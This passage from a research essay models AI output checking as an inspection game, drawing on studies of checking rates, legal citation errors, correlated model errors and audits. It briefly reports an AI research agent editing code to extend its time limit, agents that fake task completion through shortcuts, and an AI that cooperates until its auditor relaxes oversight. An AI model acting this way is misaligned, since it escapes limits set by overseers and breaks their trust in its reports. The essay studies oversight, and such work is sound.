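After the fourth stage, errors fall back to 1.5% and the cycle starts again. At every stage, only one side is at its equilibrium rate. In the second stage, for example, the error rate is 2.5%, so users are indifferent between checking and not checking. But only 9% of them check, so developers push the error rate above 2.5%. Nothing in the adjustment brings both rates to equilibrium at the same time.

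Over a whole cycle, the error rate averages 2.5% and the share of users who check averages 25%, as the equilibrium formulas predict. But in a month when the error rate is 2.5%, the share of users checking could be either 9% or 49%.

Heavier penalties make the swings wider. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's example, the average crime rate doesn't depend on the penalty, but the peak approaches 100% as the penalty becomes very large. Inspectors then hardly inspect for a long time, and crime can spread to almost everyone before they start inspecting more again.

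The cycles repeat exactly, which is specific to the copying rule in large populations. Delays would make the swings grow, because users who rely on last year's experience keep cutting checks after errors have begun to rise. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) examines other ways of learning and also finds that players keep moving toward the best response to each other's play in games whose only equilibrium is mixed. Their behavior then follows regular cycles or becomes chaotic.

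The two rates can settle if one side has better information. In a model by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector sees the current violation rate and immediately chooses the best response to it, while offenders adapt gradually. This game has a stable equilibrium with some violations and some inspection. AI users seldom know the current error rate. A developer that plans ahead might also dampen the cycle, because it can foresee that users will check more if errors rise.

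### How the loop can stick at low checking

The cycle turns at its second stage because users notice that errors are rising. Suppose a user receives 100 answers a month and the error rate jumps to 10%. If she checks 25 answers a month, she finds two or three faults a month on average. If she checks one a month, she takes about ten months on average to find her first fault. If she never checks, she finds none unless faults come to light in some other way.

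Low checking can then last indefinitely. Users who stopped checking when the error rate was 1% believe it is still 1%, and nothing they observe contradicts this. The developer skimps every time because nobody catches it, so 10% of outputs are faulty. Users lose $5 per output instead of the $1.25 they would lose in equilibrium. Both sides are making the best choice given what they know.

Damage from missed faults can break this pattern by revealing them to the user. If one missed fault in ten later comes to light, the same user would discover about one a month at an error rate of 10%, compared with one every ten months at 1%. The loop is therefore most likely to persist where damage is hard to trace to the AI. A crash reveals an error in software, but a reader may never discover that a summary left out an important fact.

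*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) gives other reasons why experience may not correct users' beliefs. An AI's performance varies between tasks, so success at one is weak evidence about another. New models also arrive within months, before users have learned much about the old ones. And people often see only part of the evidence. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gürkan showed that a person who supervises a machine may never find out whether it is better than she is, because she learns whether its advice was right only when she follows it. Qi and Wang also cite an experiment by the evaluator METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time.

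Checking can also die out because people copy each other. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, the populations are small enough for chance to eliminate a type of behaviour, and nobody can copy a behaviour that has disappeared. When there are far fewer inspectors than citizens, the outcome depends on how common crime is initially. If it is too rare for inspections to be worthwhile, all the inspectors stop inspecting, and eventually everyone commits crimes. If it is common, all the inspectors inspect and crime disappears.

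This result fits a small review team supervising many AI agents better than it fits chatbots, whose users far outnumber developers, because in the simulations with relatively more inspectors, the starting crime rate hardly mattered and crime died out more often. Real users can also start checking again without seeing someone else do it, for example after reading about a scandal. The simulations show how a checking habit might disappear from an organisation, but they make the loss look more permanent than it would be.

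*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer many times, and defines trust as checking less often. In one strategy, a user checks every round until the developer has behaved safely for a certain number of rounds, and only occasionally after that. Over 100 rounds, a user who checks the first ten and then one in ten would check a safe developer about 19 times instead of 100.

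They study how such strategies spread when people imitate success or learn by trial and error. In the long run, users may refuse an unsafe system, adopt an unsafe system (the stuck loop), or adopt a safe one. Safe adoption requires a penalty for unsafe systems that exceeds the extra cost of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to keep doing it at least occasionally. Institutions impose the penalty in this model, so it can deter the developer even when a particular user doesn't check.

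A developer in their model is either safe or unsafe for the whole relationship, so it can't start out behaving well and then cut costs once users relax. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) includes that strategy, and compares it to an AI system that cooperates until its auditor relaxes oversight. People who trust after a run of good behaviour and then check occasionally still do well in a wide range of social interactions. But the paper's model assumes that lost trust never returns, which probably makes betrayal more damaging than it is for a chatbot developer, whose users often stay after finding mistakes.

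### Training a solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues also tested their solver-auditor game on two language models. The solver receives a programming problem and either writes code or declines. The auditor then reads the code and either accepts it or writes a test that it expects the code to fail. Both began as the same open-weight model with seven billion parameters, and training rewarded each according to the outcome.

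Since the game has no stable resting point for models that learn gradually, the researchers let the rewards change during training. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight reward schemes, favouring those that had recently produced good results while still trying the others. It measured results by giving 1 point for correct code that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor caught, and 0.1 for declining. It deducted 0.3 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed bug.

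With changing rewards, the share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%. It ended at about 60% under two fixed reward schemes and at 62% when the solver trained alone, so the final rate with changing rewards was 52% lower than the best alternative. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one trained with a fixed reward for correct answers.

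Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. It mostly declined problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it failed 86%, compared with 58% of all problems. But on the separate set, it solved fewer problems in total than the solver with the fixed reward and scored lower on the researchers' own points system. A user who needs an answer to every question might prefer the less cautious solver.

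One of the fixed schemes got stuck. Partway through training, its auditor let code pass 99.7% of the time, and missed bugs made up most of the failures. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the auditor had too little reason to inspect once correct code became common. That is the feedback loop on a small scale, but the explanation can't be complete, because about 60% of this solver's answers to new problems were still wrong, which left the auditor plenty of bugs to find. Perhaps the reward for catching a bug was too small given the difficulty of writing a good test.

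They propose preventing this by having a judge examine every answer that the auditor flags and a hidden random sample of the rest, though the experiment did not test this. An auditor that stayed silent could then not conceal all of the solver's mistakes, but the penalty must still be large enough to deter them.

The results also depended on how often the rewards changed. With about the same total amount of training, 40 long rounds worked best, followed by 80 and then 160 short ones. If the rewards change before both models have adapted, the controller evaluates each scheme using behaviour that the previous one produced. A regulator would have the same problem if it revised its penalties faster than companies could respond.

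The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Programming is also an unusually favourable case, since tests can show whether code works. A market of users and developers has no controller that monitors both sides and adjusts their payoffs, so the fixed schemes resemble it more closely.

### When a better AI leads to worse work

In the feedback loop, errors rise because the developer takes less care. But finished work can get worse even if the developer does nothing wrong and the AI improves. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox, because it occurs as AI systems are scaled up.

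In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours. Each project takes some time to set up, the AI attempts it, and the worker chooses how long to spend reviewing and correcting the result. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the AI fails with probability q and the worker reviews for t hours, the project succeeds with probability

1 − qe⁻ᵗ.

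The table compares a worker who knows how good the AI is with one who overrates it. In the table, each worker has 100 hours, and each project takes one hour to set up. The second worker believes that increasing the AI's scale reduces failures three times as fast, in logarithmic terms, as it really does.

| AI's true success rate | What the second worker believes | Successful projects, accurate belief | Successful projects, AI overrated |
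|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no useful AI) | 0% | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 26% | 33 | 32 |
| 21% | 50% | 36 | 21 |
| 50% | 88% | 50 | 50 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 21%, the worker who overrates it stops reviewing. She attempts 100 projects, but only 21 succeed, fewer than she would complete without AI. The paradox disappears in the last row because the AI is good enough that reviewing isn't worth the time, so her mistaken belief no longer affects what she does.

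Qi and Wang prove that a larger AI never lowers performance in this model if the worker judges it correctly or underrates it. Overrating lowers performance only when it exceeds a certain level. Underrating wastes some of the benefit. A worker who made the opposite mistake, underrating the 50% system, would complete about 43 projects instead of 50, still more than the 32 she could complete alone. When workers overrate the AI, the company's profit can fall more sharply than the number of successes, because the company pays for the AI on every project, including those that fail.

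The result also depends on the worker's goal matching the model's measure of performance. Huang and colleagues find that a more capable AI can lower the quality of work even when workers have no mistaken beliefs about it. Workers who verify poorly hand over too many tasks because they value the effort they save more than the quality they lose. Correcting workers' beliefs would therefore not help here, as it would in Qi and Wang's case.

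It is hard to tell from the number of bad results alone whether the AI's output or people's checking has got worse. If the AI's error rate before checking rises, the developer is taking less care or users are giving the AI harder tasks. If that rate falls while more errors reach the final work, people are checking too little or too badly.

### Less practice for checkers

Reviewers may also lose the ability to find errors. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a company whose AI outperforms its workers when it functions but sometimes fails, leaving them to do the job unaided. The company chooses the workers' engagement, h, which is the share of the work it routes through them, for example by having them review outputs closely or handle some cases themselves.

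Workers lose skill when they leave the job to the AI and gain skill when they stay involved. Let π be the probability that the AI fails, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. In the model, learning is proportional to φhπ and forgetting to γ(1 − h), with the remaining factors the same for both. Skill therefore stays constant when

h = γ/(φπ + γ).

The required engagement rises as failures become rarer. With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, values from one of Singh and colleagues' examples, workers have to stay engaged in 67% of the work if the AI fails 30% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues call this the automation paradox, while Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calls it the reliability paradox. Bauer estimates that software developers need 75% engagement at an AI failure rate of 30%, and that radiologists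 need 92% at a failure rate of 10%.

Companies have an incentive to do the opposite. In Singh and colleagues' model, a company whose workers can't move to another employer reduces their engagement as it expects the AI to become more reliable, because it will need their skill less often. This can be sensible. The formula gives the engagement that preserves skill, but preserving skill may not be worthwhile if failures are rare and do little harm.

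The paradox also depends on the formula's assumption that people need AI failures to practise on. If they learned just as much by watching the AI succeed, the required engagement would be γ/(φ + γ), or 37.5% with the same numbers, however reliable the AI was. Workers who must judge whether an answer is right probably learn from both successes and failures.

There is some evidence that skill declines. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Bauer notes that other researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline. The study also measured how well doctors work without AI, which is related to how well they check its output but not the same.

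If practice does matter for checking, the detection share d falls as errors become rarer, which adds another step to the loop. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if they lose no skill, and paying them to stay alert also becomes more expensive. In the third row of the first table, careless output has an error rate of 3% and 83% of users check. If d then falls from 80% to 60%, the checking threshold rises from 2.5% to 3.3%. Checking is no longer worthwhile even for careless output, so users stop and the developer always skimps. With the same technology, faults that reach users rise from 0.8% of outputs to 3%.

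## Measuring how much people check AI output

Applying the AI model to a real case first requires a checking rate. Published rates range from 1% to 75%, and much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a check and whether they count people or outputs.

### What counts as a check

In the model, a check takes the user time, effort or money, reveals a share of the faults and happens before she relies on the output. Examples include opening a cited source, running a test on code, reading code line by line, redoing a calculation and asking an expert. Glancing at an answer to see whether it sounds right does not count as a check, although it may determine which answers she checks.

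Checks differ in how much effort they take and what they reveal, so a checking rate means little unless we know which type of check it counts. A user can open a source in seconds and find out whether the reference was invented, but has to read the source to learn whether it supports the claim.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* separates three things that researchers often mix up: doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it. It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification. The checking rate counts attempts, and the detection share (d) is the proportion of faults that those attempts find. Nearly all the studies in that review measure reliance, which can't be used in place of either number. If 60% of users accept a wrong answer, perhaps 40% checked it and all of them found the fault, or perhaps everyone checked it and only 40% found the fault.

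AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, so checking only the result may not be enough. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where agents sometimes appeared to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. They also recount how Sakana AI's research agent tried to edit the code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran over it. A user would have to inspect the agent's steps to find such faults, which makes checking more work. Passi and Singh don't report how often users check.

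### Why surveys, logs and experiments disagree

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said always, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

These figures are shares of people, but the model's checking rate is a share of outputs. If 75% of users check one answer in 20 and the rest never check, users check less than 4% of answers overall. Respondents also meant different things by checking. A quarter mentioned comparing answers with other sources, while 11% said they checked if something looked suspicious. People may also overstate how often they check because checking sounds responsible.

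Browsing records give a much lower figure. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. Users clicked a source in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

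The 1% figure leaves out some checks. A user might run a second search or ask a colleague, and the researchers could match only the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the summaries in April, by which time some had probably changed. The figure may also count clicks that weren't checks, since someone can click on a source to read more about a topic without doubting the summary. 26% of visits to a page with a summary ended the browsing session, so no online check immediately followed those visits.

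A low click rate may be sensible. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found error rates of 6.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 15% for GPT-5. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and reveals 80% of faults. At an error rate of 6.3%, checking is worthwhile only if a missed fault would waste more than about ten minutes of the user's time. At 15%, the threshold is about four minutes. Many searches have less at stake than that. However, these error rates come from different products and questions, and Pew didn't measure the accuracy of Google's summaries.

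People tend to check more in experiments. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. 82 participants (41%) visited at least one website other than an AI tool for every question, 63 (32%) never did, and the other 54 did so for some questions. Participants together therefore checked between 46% and 64% of the answers.

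The setting encouraged checking. Participants had a web search button beside the chatbot, knew that researchers were tracking them, and saw far more errors than most users would. Money can't explain much of the checking. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus a 10p accuracy bonus per question, so a perfect check would have gained them 5p on average, the pay for about 14 seconds' work.

| Evidence | What it counts as checking | Checking rate | Error rate |
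|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: Google searches with an AI summary | Clicking on a source in the summary | 1% of visits | Not measured |
| Kelley and colleagues: survey of American adults | Saying that one checks at least sometimes | 75% of people | Not measured |
| Yazan and colleagues: factual questions | Visiting a website other than an AI tool | 46–64% of answers | 50% |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*: medical questions, with a confidence rating for each answer | Reporting an internet search | 51% of wrong answers, 40% of right ones | 50% |

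### Code, medicine and other work

Evidence about AI-written code is indirect. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines 9,830 conversations with its AI model Claude from one week in January 2026. In the 12.3% of conversations that produced code, documents or other finished items, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning than in the rest, although they gave more detailed instructions.

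This could mean that finished-looking work discourages checking, but the researchers couldn't see whether people ran the code, which is the most natural way to check it, because that happens outside the conversation. They also left out short exchanges and grouped code with documents, which people check differently. Measuring how often people check code would require records of which changes someone tested or reviewed before using them. The records would also have to separate automatic tests from human review, since the two find different faults and take very different amounts of effort.

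The medical figures in the table come from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, in which 192 members of the public answered eight difficult medical questions with AI help. The figures are therefore weak evidence about doctors, who know more and face greater consequences. In the same experiment, participants who saw a confidence rating for each step of the AI's reasoning made fewer outside checks than those who saw no ratings, apparently because they relied on the ratings instead.

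Kelley and colleagues give no separate rate of checking for other workplaces, but they do report some of the reasons people gave. Some respondents checked because they were responsible for the result or feared embarrassment, and one checked because the employer required it. Others said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time. In the model, the first group has a high L, the loss from a missed fault, and the second group has a high k, the burden of a check.

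### Does checking fall as accuracy rises?

Yazan and colleagues gave every participant three right and three wrong chatbot answers. Participants were no more likely to visit other websites when an answer was wrong. Because the chatbot's overall accuracy was the same for everyone, the experiment tested whether people could pick out individual errors. It could not show how much they would check a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time instead of 50%. The medical experiment has the same limitation.

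Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. This fits the idea that people who expect fewer errors check less. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes.

Some people always checked and others never did. This split would fit a mixed equilibrium, but it could also arise if checking were a personal habit. People answered six questions without feedback, so they had little chance to adjust, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

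*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a 2008 study in which people who had seen an automated aid make errors checked its advice more. This fits the expectation that people check less when output is more accurate. The 2026 paper suggests that people may therefore learn less from an assistant that is always right, because they have no reason to check it. This prediction is about learning, but it depends on the same link between accuracy and checking.

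A direct test would randomly assign people to AI systems with different error rates, such as 2%, 10% and 30%. Participants would need enough rounds and feedback to learn the rate, and each check would have to take some of their time or money. If people check less as accuracy rises, that supports the model's prediction about users. Testing its prediction about producers requires a producer who can choose the error rate and loses money when users catch faults, as in the laboratory inspection games between people.

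### What court records can show

Court decisions provide an unusually detailed public record of lawyers submitting invented citations. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about false AI-generated material, with the type of error and any fine. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts the American decisions in that database that involve a lawyer. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

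The number of recorded cases can rise even if lawyers check just as carefully, because it is the product of four things: how many filings lawyers draft with AI, what share of those drafts contain a fault, how often lawyers fail to remove it, and how often a court notices and writes about it. If lawyers used AI three times as much and courts noticed twice the share of faults, recorded cases would rise sixfold with no change in checking or accuracy.

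The database also can't show how often lawyers check AI output, because it leaves out those who find and remove an invented citation. According to Vaquill, Charlotin cautions on the site that the database does not cover all fake citations. In 2025, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) used the database to sample 114 American cases involving lawyers, and noted that the sample was out of date almost immediately.

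The error rate is easier to measure. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or had a different name, so the full error rates are higher.

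### Estimating the numbers for legal citations

A lawyer needs k, d and L to know whether checking is worthwhile. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, knows of no empirical estimate of how much a wrong citation costs relative to an unnecessary review, and tries ratios of 1, 5 and 10. At GPT-5.1's error rate, a perfect check of a single citation is worthwhile only if a wrong citation costs more than 15 times as much as the check, so it is not worthwhile at any of these ratios. But courts punish lawyers for a filing rather than for each citation, so the filing is a better unit for this comparison.

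**The cost of a check.** Researchers could measure the cost of checking a citation by timing lawyers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) has a suitable design, in which people judge AI answers, 30% of them wrong, while researchers record the time and accuracy of each judgement. Without such figures for lawyers, suppose that a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour takes two minutes to confirm that a case exists. Each check then costs $10, or $100 for a filing with ten citations.

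Looking up a case in a complete database should reveal almost every invented one, but it doesn't show whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument. Demir reports citations to real cases that don't support the argument in 933 of 2,203 court matters. Finding these errors requires reading the case, which might take 20 minutes and cost $100 per citation. Lawyers' own estimates of d, the share of errors that a check detects, are probably too high. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that people's confidence in their ability to verify AI solutions exceeded their actual ability in every round.

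Software can lower k, but k includes more than the software's price. A lawyer also has to investigate each warning, even if it turns out to be a false alarm. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in legal texts, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That proportion would be higher in real filings, where errors are rarer than in the test.

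**The cost of a missed fault.** This is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Penalties vary widely:

- Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions in Delaware.
- Charlotin lists a $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous.
- Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports costs of up to $10,000 for a lawyer whom the judge also barred from the case.
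- Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports nearly $39,000, which went to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

A lawyer's reputation would also suffer. The chance of punishment is unknown because nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed, but we can calculate how high that chance must be for checking to be worthwhile.

The table assumes a filing with ten citations, a check that costs $100 and finds every invented case, and errors that occur independently.

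| Model that drafted the filing | False citations | Filings with at least one | Chance of punishment needed, if the penalty is $3,000 | Chance needed, if the penalty is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 | 25% | 94% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Best mid-2024 GPT-4o | 1.23% | 12% | 29% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% | 6.8% | 2.0% |

With GPT-5.1 and a $10,000 penalty, checking is worthwhile for a lawyer if courts punish more than one in 50 filings that contain an invented case. Opposing lawyers have an incentive to look for invented cases, so the chance of punishment may well be higher than that. With the best GPT-4o version, skipping the check is easier to justify. If false citations cluster in a few filings, fewer filings contain one, so the chance of punishment must be higher than the table shows for checking to be worthwhile.

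Reading every case would raise the cost to $1,000 per filing. The chance of punishment would have to be ten times as high to justify that cost for catching invented citations alone. Reading the cases may still be worthwhile because it also finds misused ones, which the error rates in the table don't include.

In these cases, the courts punished the lawyer, not OpenAI. F, OpenAI's loss when a lawyer catches a false citation, therefore depends mainly on whether she stops using ChatGPT. Each of the eight models was the default for free users during its part of Liu and colleagues' test period. At the earlier illustrative figure of 2 cents for a free user, OpenAI would lose only about a tenth of a cent per citation, even if the user caught every one of GPT-5.1's false citations. It could lose far more from a law firm with a large contract. OpenAI could estimate F from its cancellation records,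 but outsiders can't.

### When the numbers don't match

Suppose a survey of lawyers found that half filed GPT-5.1's citations unchecked, although they faced a 5% chance of a $10,000 penalty. According to the table, they should all have checked. There are several possible reasons why half didn't, and each could be tested in a different way.

Users may underestimate the error rate. A lawyer who remembers GPT-4o's accuracy would think a check was worthwhile only if the chance of punishment was at least 8.6%. Courts have noted that people who represent themselves often don't know that AI can invent cases. If this is why users check so little, telling them the true error rate should make them check more.

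Others may not check because they bear too little of the loss. Liu and colleagues point out that when a lawyer doesn't check, opposing lawyers and judges have to. The client can also lose the case. The New York judge who imposed the $39,000 payment had already ended the case as a punishment. In Delaware, three lawyers broke the rules but only two paid, because the third had received the filing at the last minute. If so, people should check more when they bear more of the loss.

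If checking were instead a matter of habit, the same people would check, or not check, regardless of the stakes or the AI's accuracy. Researchers could look for this by following individuals across important and trivial tasks, or before and after a change of model. Habit can also cause too much checking, for example if a firm keeps a rule it wrote for a much less accurate system.

The estimate of k may also be wrong. Some lawyers have told courts that they didn't have time to check. If an hour just before a deadline is worth $1,500 rather than $300, the chance of punishment needed to make checking worthwhile rises from 2% to 10%, and skipping the check becomes the better choice.

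### What the data leave out

In an inspection game, two sides respond to each other, but most of this evidence covers only one side. Pew Research Center and Kelley and colleagues observed users without measuring accuracy, while Liu and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often lawyers check the output. None of them observed how much developers spend to prevent errors.

The ChatGPT results show how easy it is to read too much into such data. False citations fell sharply and then rose again, as they might if lawyers had stopped checking and OpenAI had responded by taking less care. But the models also changed in other ways. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while the GPT-4o models cited much less familiar ones, and newer models put more citations in each document. OpenAI may also have improved other abilities without considering legal citations.

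A fall in checking would be just as ambiguous. Within the model, people could check less because accuracy became easier for the developer to achieve, or because the developer lost more from each caught fault. If the developer can choose any error rate, people could also check less because each check took more effort. Outside the model, people might be using AI for less important tasks, or might have lost interest in checking. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the checking rate, the error rate before checks and the developer's effort for the same product at several dates.

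Changes that developers announce are a partial substitute. OpenAI published the dates on which it shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's standard thinking time in early 2026. A company that had recorded its employees' checks and the errors they found could compare the weeks before and after those dates. If errors rose and employees then checked more, this would support the model's account of how users behave. It would not show whether OpenAI made the change because it expected few users to notice.

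## Ways to raise checking or accuracy, and what each one changes

A law firm can increase checking by making its lawyers check every AI citation, but this will barely reduce errors if the AI rarely invents cases. If a developer's error rate becomes visible, its AI may make fewer errors while users stop checking altogether. Anyone choosing a measure should first decide whether they want more checking or fewer errors.

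Most users want fewer errors, and checking is only extra work to them. But an organisation may want more checking even when it doesn't reduce errors, for example to learn the true error rate or to keep its reviewers in practice.

The table shows the effects of several measures, using the same numbers as before. A check costs the user $1 and finds 80% of faults, a missed fault costs her $50, and the developer loses $1 for each fault she catches. Each cell gives the share of outputs that people check, then the error rate before checks.

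| Measure | Two levels of care | Continuous choice | In laboratory games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25%, 2.5% | 25%, 2.5% | |
| Penalty for a caught fault doubles | 12.5%, 2.5% | 12.5%, 2.5% | Checking and offending usually both fall |
| Developer also loses $0.50 on each missed fault | 0%, 1% | 0%, 1.6% | |
| Checks cost half as much | 25%, 1.25% | 100%, 1.25% | Inspectors check more when checks are cheaper |
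| Catching a fault is worth twice as much to the user | 25%, 1.25% | 100%, 1.25% | Checking rises and offending falls |
| Users can see the error rate | 0%, 1% | 0%, 2.5% | |
| An auditor commits to checking 26% of outputs | 26%, 1% | 26%, 2.45% | |
| Everyone uses an AI check that finds 25% of faults | 0% by hand, 1% | 0% by hand, 2.2% | |
| Everyone uses an AI check that finds 15% of faults | 7% by hand, 2.9% | 0% by hand, 2.9% | |

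In theory, doubling the penalty for caught faults raises neither checking nor accuracy, although real developers would probably become somewhat more careful, as the subjects in laboratory games did. A penalty for faults that users miss works better in both versions of the model, but it requires someone to trace the damage back to the AI.

Making checks easier halves the error rate in both versions but increases checking in only one, so a company that buys a checking tool should judge it by how many errors remain.

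### Letting a second AI do the checking

Having a second AI model check the output lowers k, the cost of a check. But it can also lower d, the share of faults a check finds, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose every user runs an AI check that costs 2 cents, gives no false alarms and finds 25% of faults. The developer still loses $1 for each fault caught. If it has only two levels of care to choose from, skimping saves it 1.8 cents per output but adds nine faults per hundred outputs. The AI check catches a quarter of those, which costs the developer 0.25 × 0.09 × $1 = 2.25 cents per output, so it takes full care. Faults fall to 1% of outputs, which is too low for anyone to pay $1 for a check by hand, and the user's average cost falls from $1.25 to about $0.40.

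If the AI check finds only 15% of faults, skimping costs the developer 1.35 cents, so the developer would always skimp unless people checked too. Because the AI check has already removed some of the faults that people would have found, the error rate has to rise to 2.9% before a check by hand is worth $1, and people then check only 7% of outputs. Faults now reach users in 2.3% of outputs, up from 2% before the tool existed. No single user would gain by giving up the tool, because it saves her more than 2 cents per output.

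With these numbers, the threshold is a detection share of 20%. If the developer can choose any error rate, there is no sudden jump, but the weaker tool still raises errors and the stronger one still reduces them.

AI reviewers vary widely in the share of errors they find. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested them on 150 errors planted in AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A single review found between 20% and 40% of the errors on average, depending on the reviewer and its instructions. GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in legal texts. In Song's experiment, about two thirds or more of the reviewers' findings did not match a planted error. Some of these may have been real faults, but someone has to investigate each warning, so an AI check takes people's time as well as the money to run the model.

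### Models that make the same mistakes

One simple AI check is to ask a second model the same question and flag any disagreement. The check misses a fault when both models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% for legal questions.

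To see how this affects d, suppose the second model also fails on half of the questions the first one gets wrong. The comparison would then miss 17% of faults if the two models' wrong answers matched only by chance, 30% if they matched at the 60% rate, and about 44% if they matched at the 87% rate.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian experiment, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The problem extends to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecast errors of three models from different companies, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

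*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a formula for two reviewers. If each misses a share p of faults and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss a fault with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would both miss 1%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 5.5%, and with a perfect correlation the second reviewer would add nothing.

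Users can reduce shared errors by choosing a checker that differs from the model it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models and found that checks across model families improved accuracy more than checks within a family or by the same model. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that a measure of shared failure was about half as high for the pairs of models whose outputs differed most in structure as for the most similar pairs. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

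It is less clear whether better models will make better checkers. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even across companies, while Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking solutions from other model families. The studies measured different abilities, since Kim and colleagues compared answers that models gave on their own, while Lu and colleagues gave the checker a finished solution to judge. This suggests asking the second model to look for faults in the first model's answer, rather than only comparing the two models' answers.

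Song's experiment partly supports mixing models. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come as much from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer as from its being a different model.

If everybody uses the same AI checker, the developer could learn which faults it misses and spend less on preventing them. A user who wants to deter such skimping should therefore occasionally check by hand outputs that the checker has passed.

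### Audits at a fixed rate

An auditor who commits to checking a fixed share of outputs keeps checking when the developer becomes careful, whereas users stop. If the auditor checks just over 25% of outputs before users rely on them, a developer with two levels of care to choose from always takes full care, and 1% of outputs are faulty. The expected cost per output falls from $1.25 to about $0.65, of which $0.25 is for the audits and $0.40 is for the faults that get through.

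When the developer can choose any error rate, errors don't fall suddenly once the checking rate passes 25%. A checking rate of 26% reduces errors only to 2.45% and the expected cost to $1.23. The best checking rate is about 60%, which reduces errors to 1.6% and the expected cost to $1.02. An auditor who doesn't know which version fits could raise the checking rate in steps and see whether errors fall suddenly or gradually.

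An audit that is too small only replaces checks users would have made. If an auditor examines 10% of outputs after users have relied on them, users cut their own checking from 25% to about 15%, and errors stay at 2.5%.

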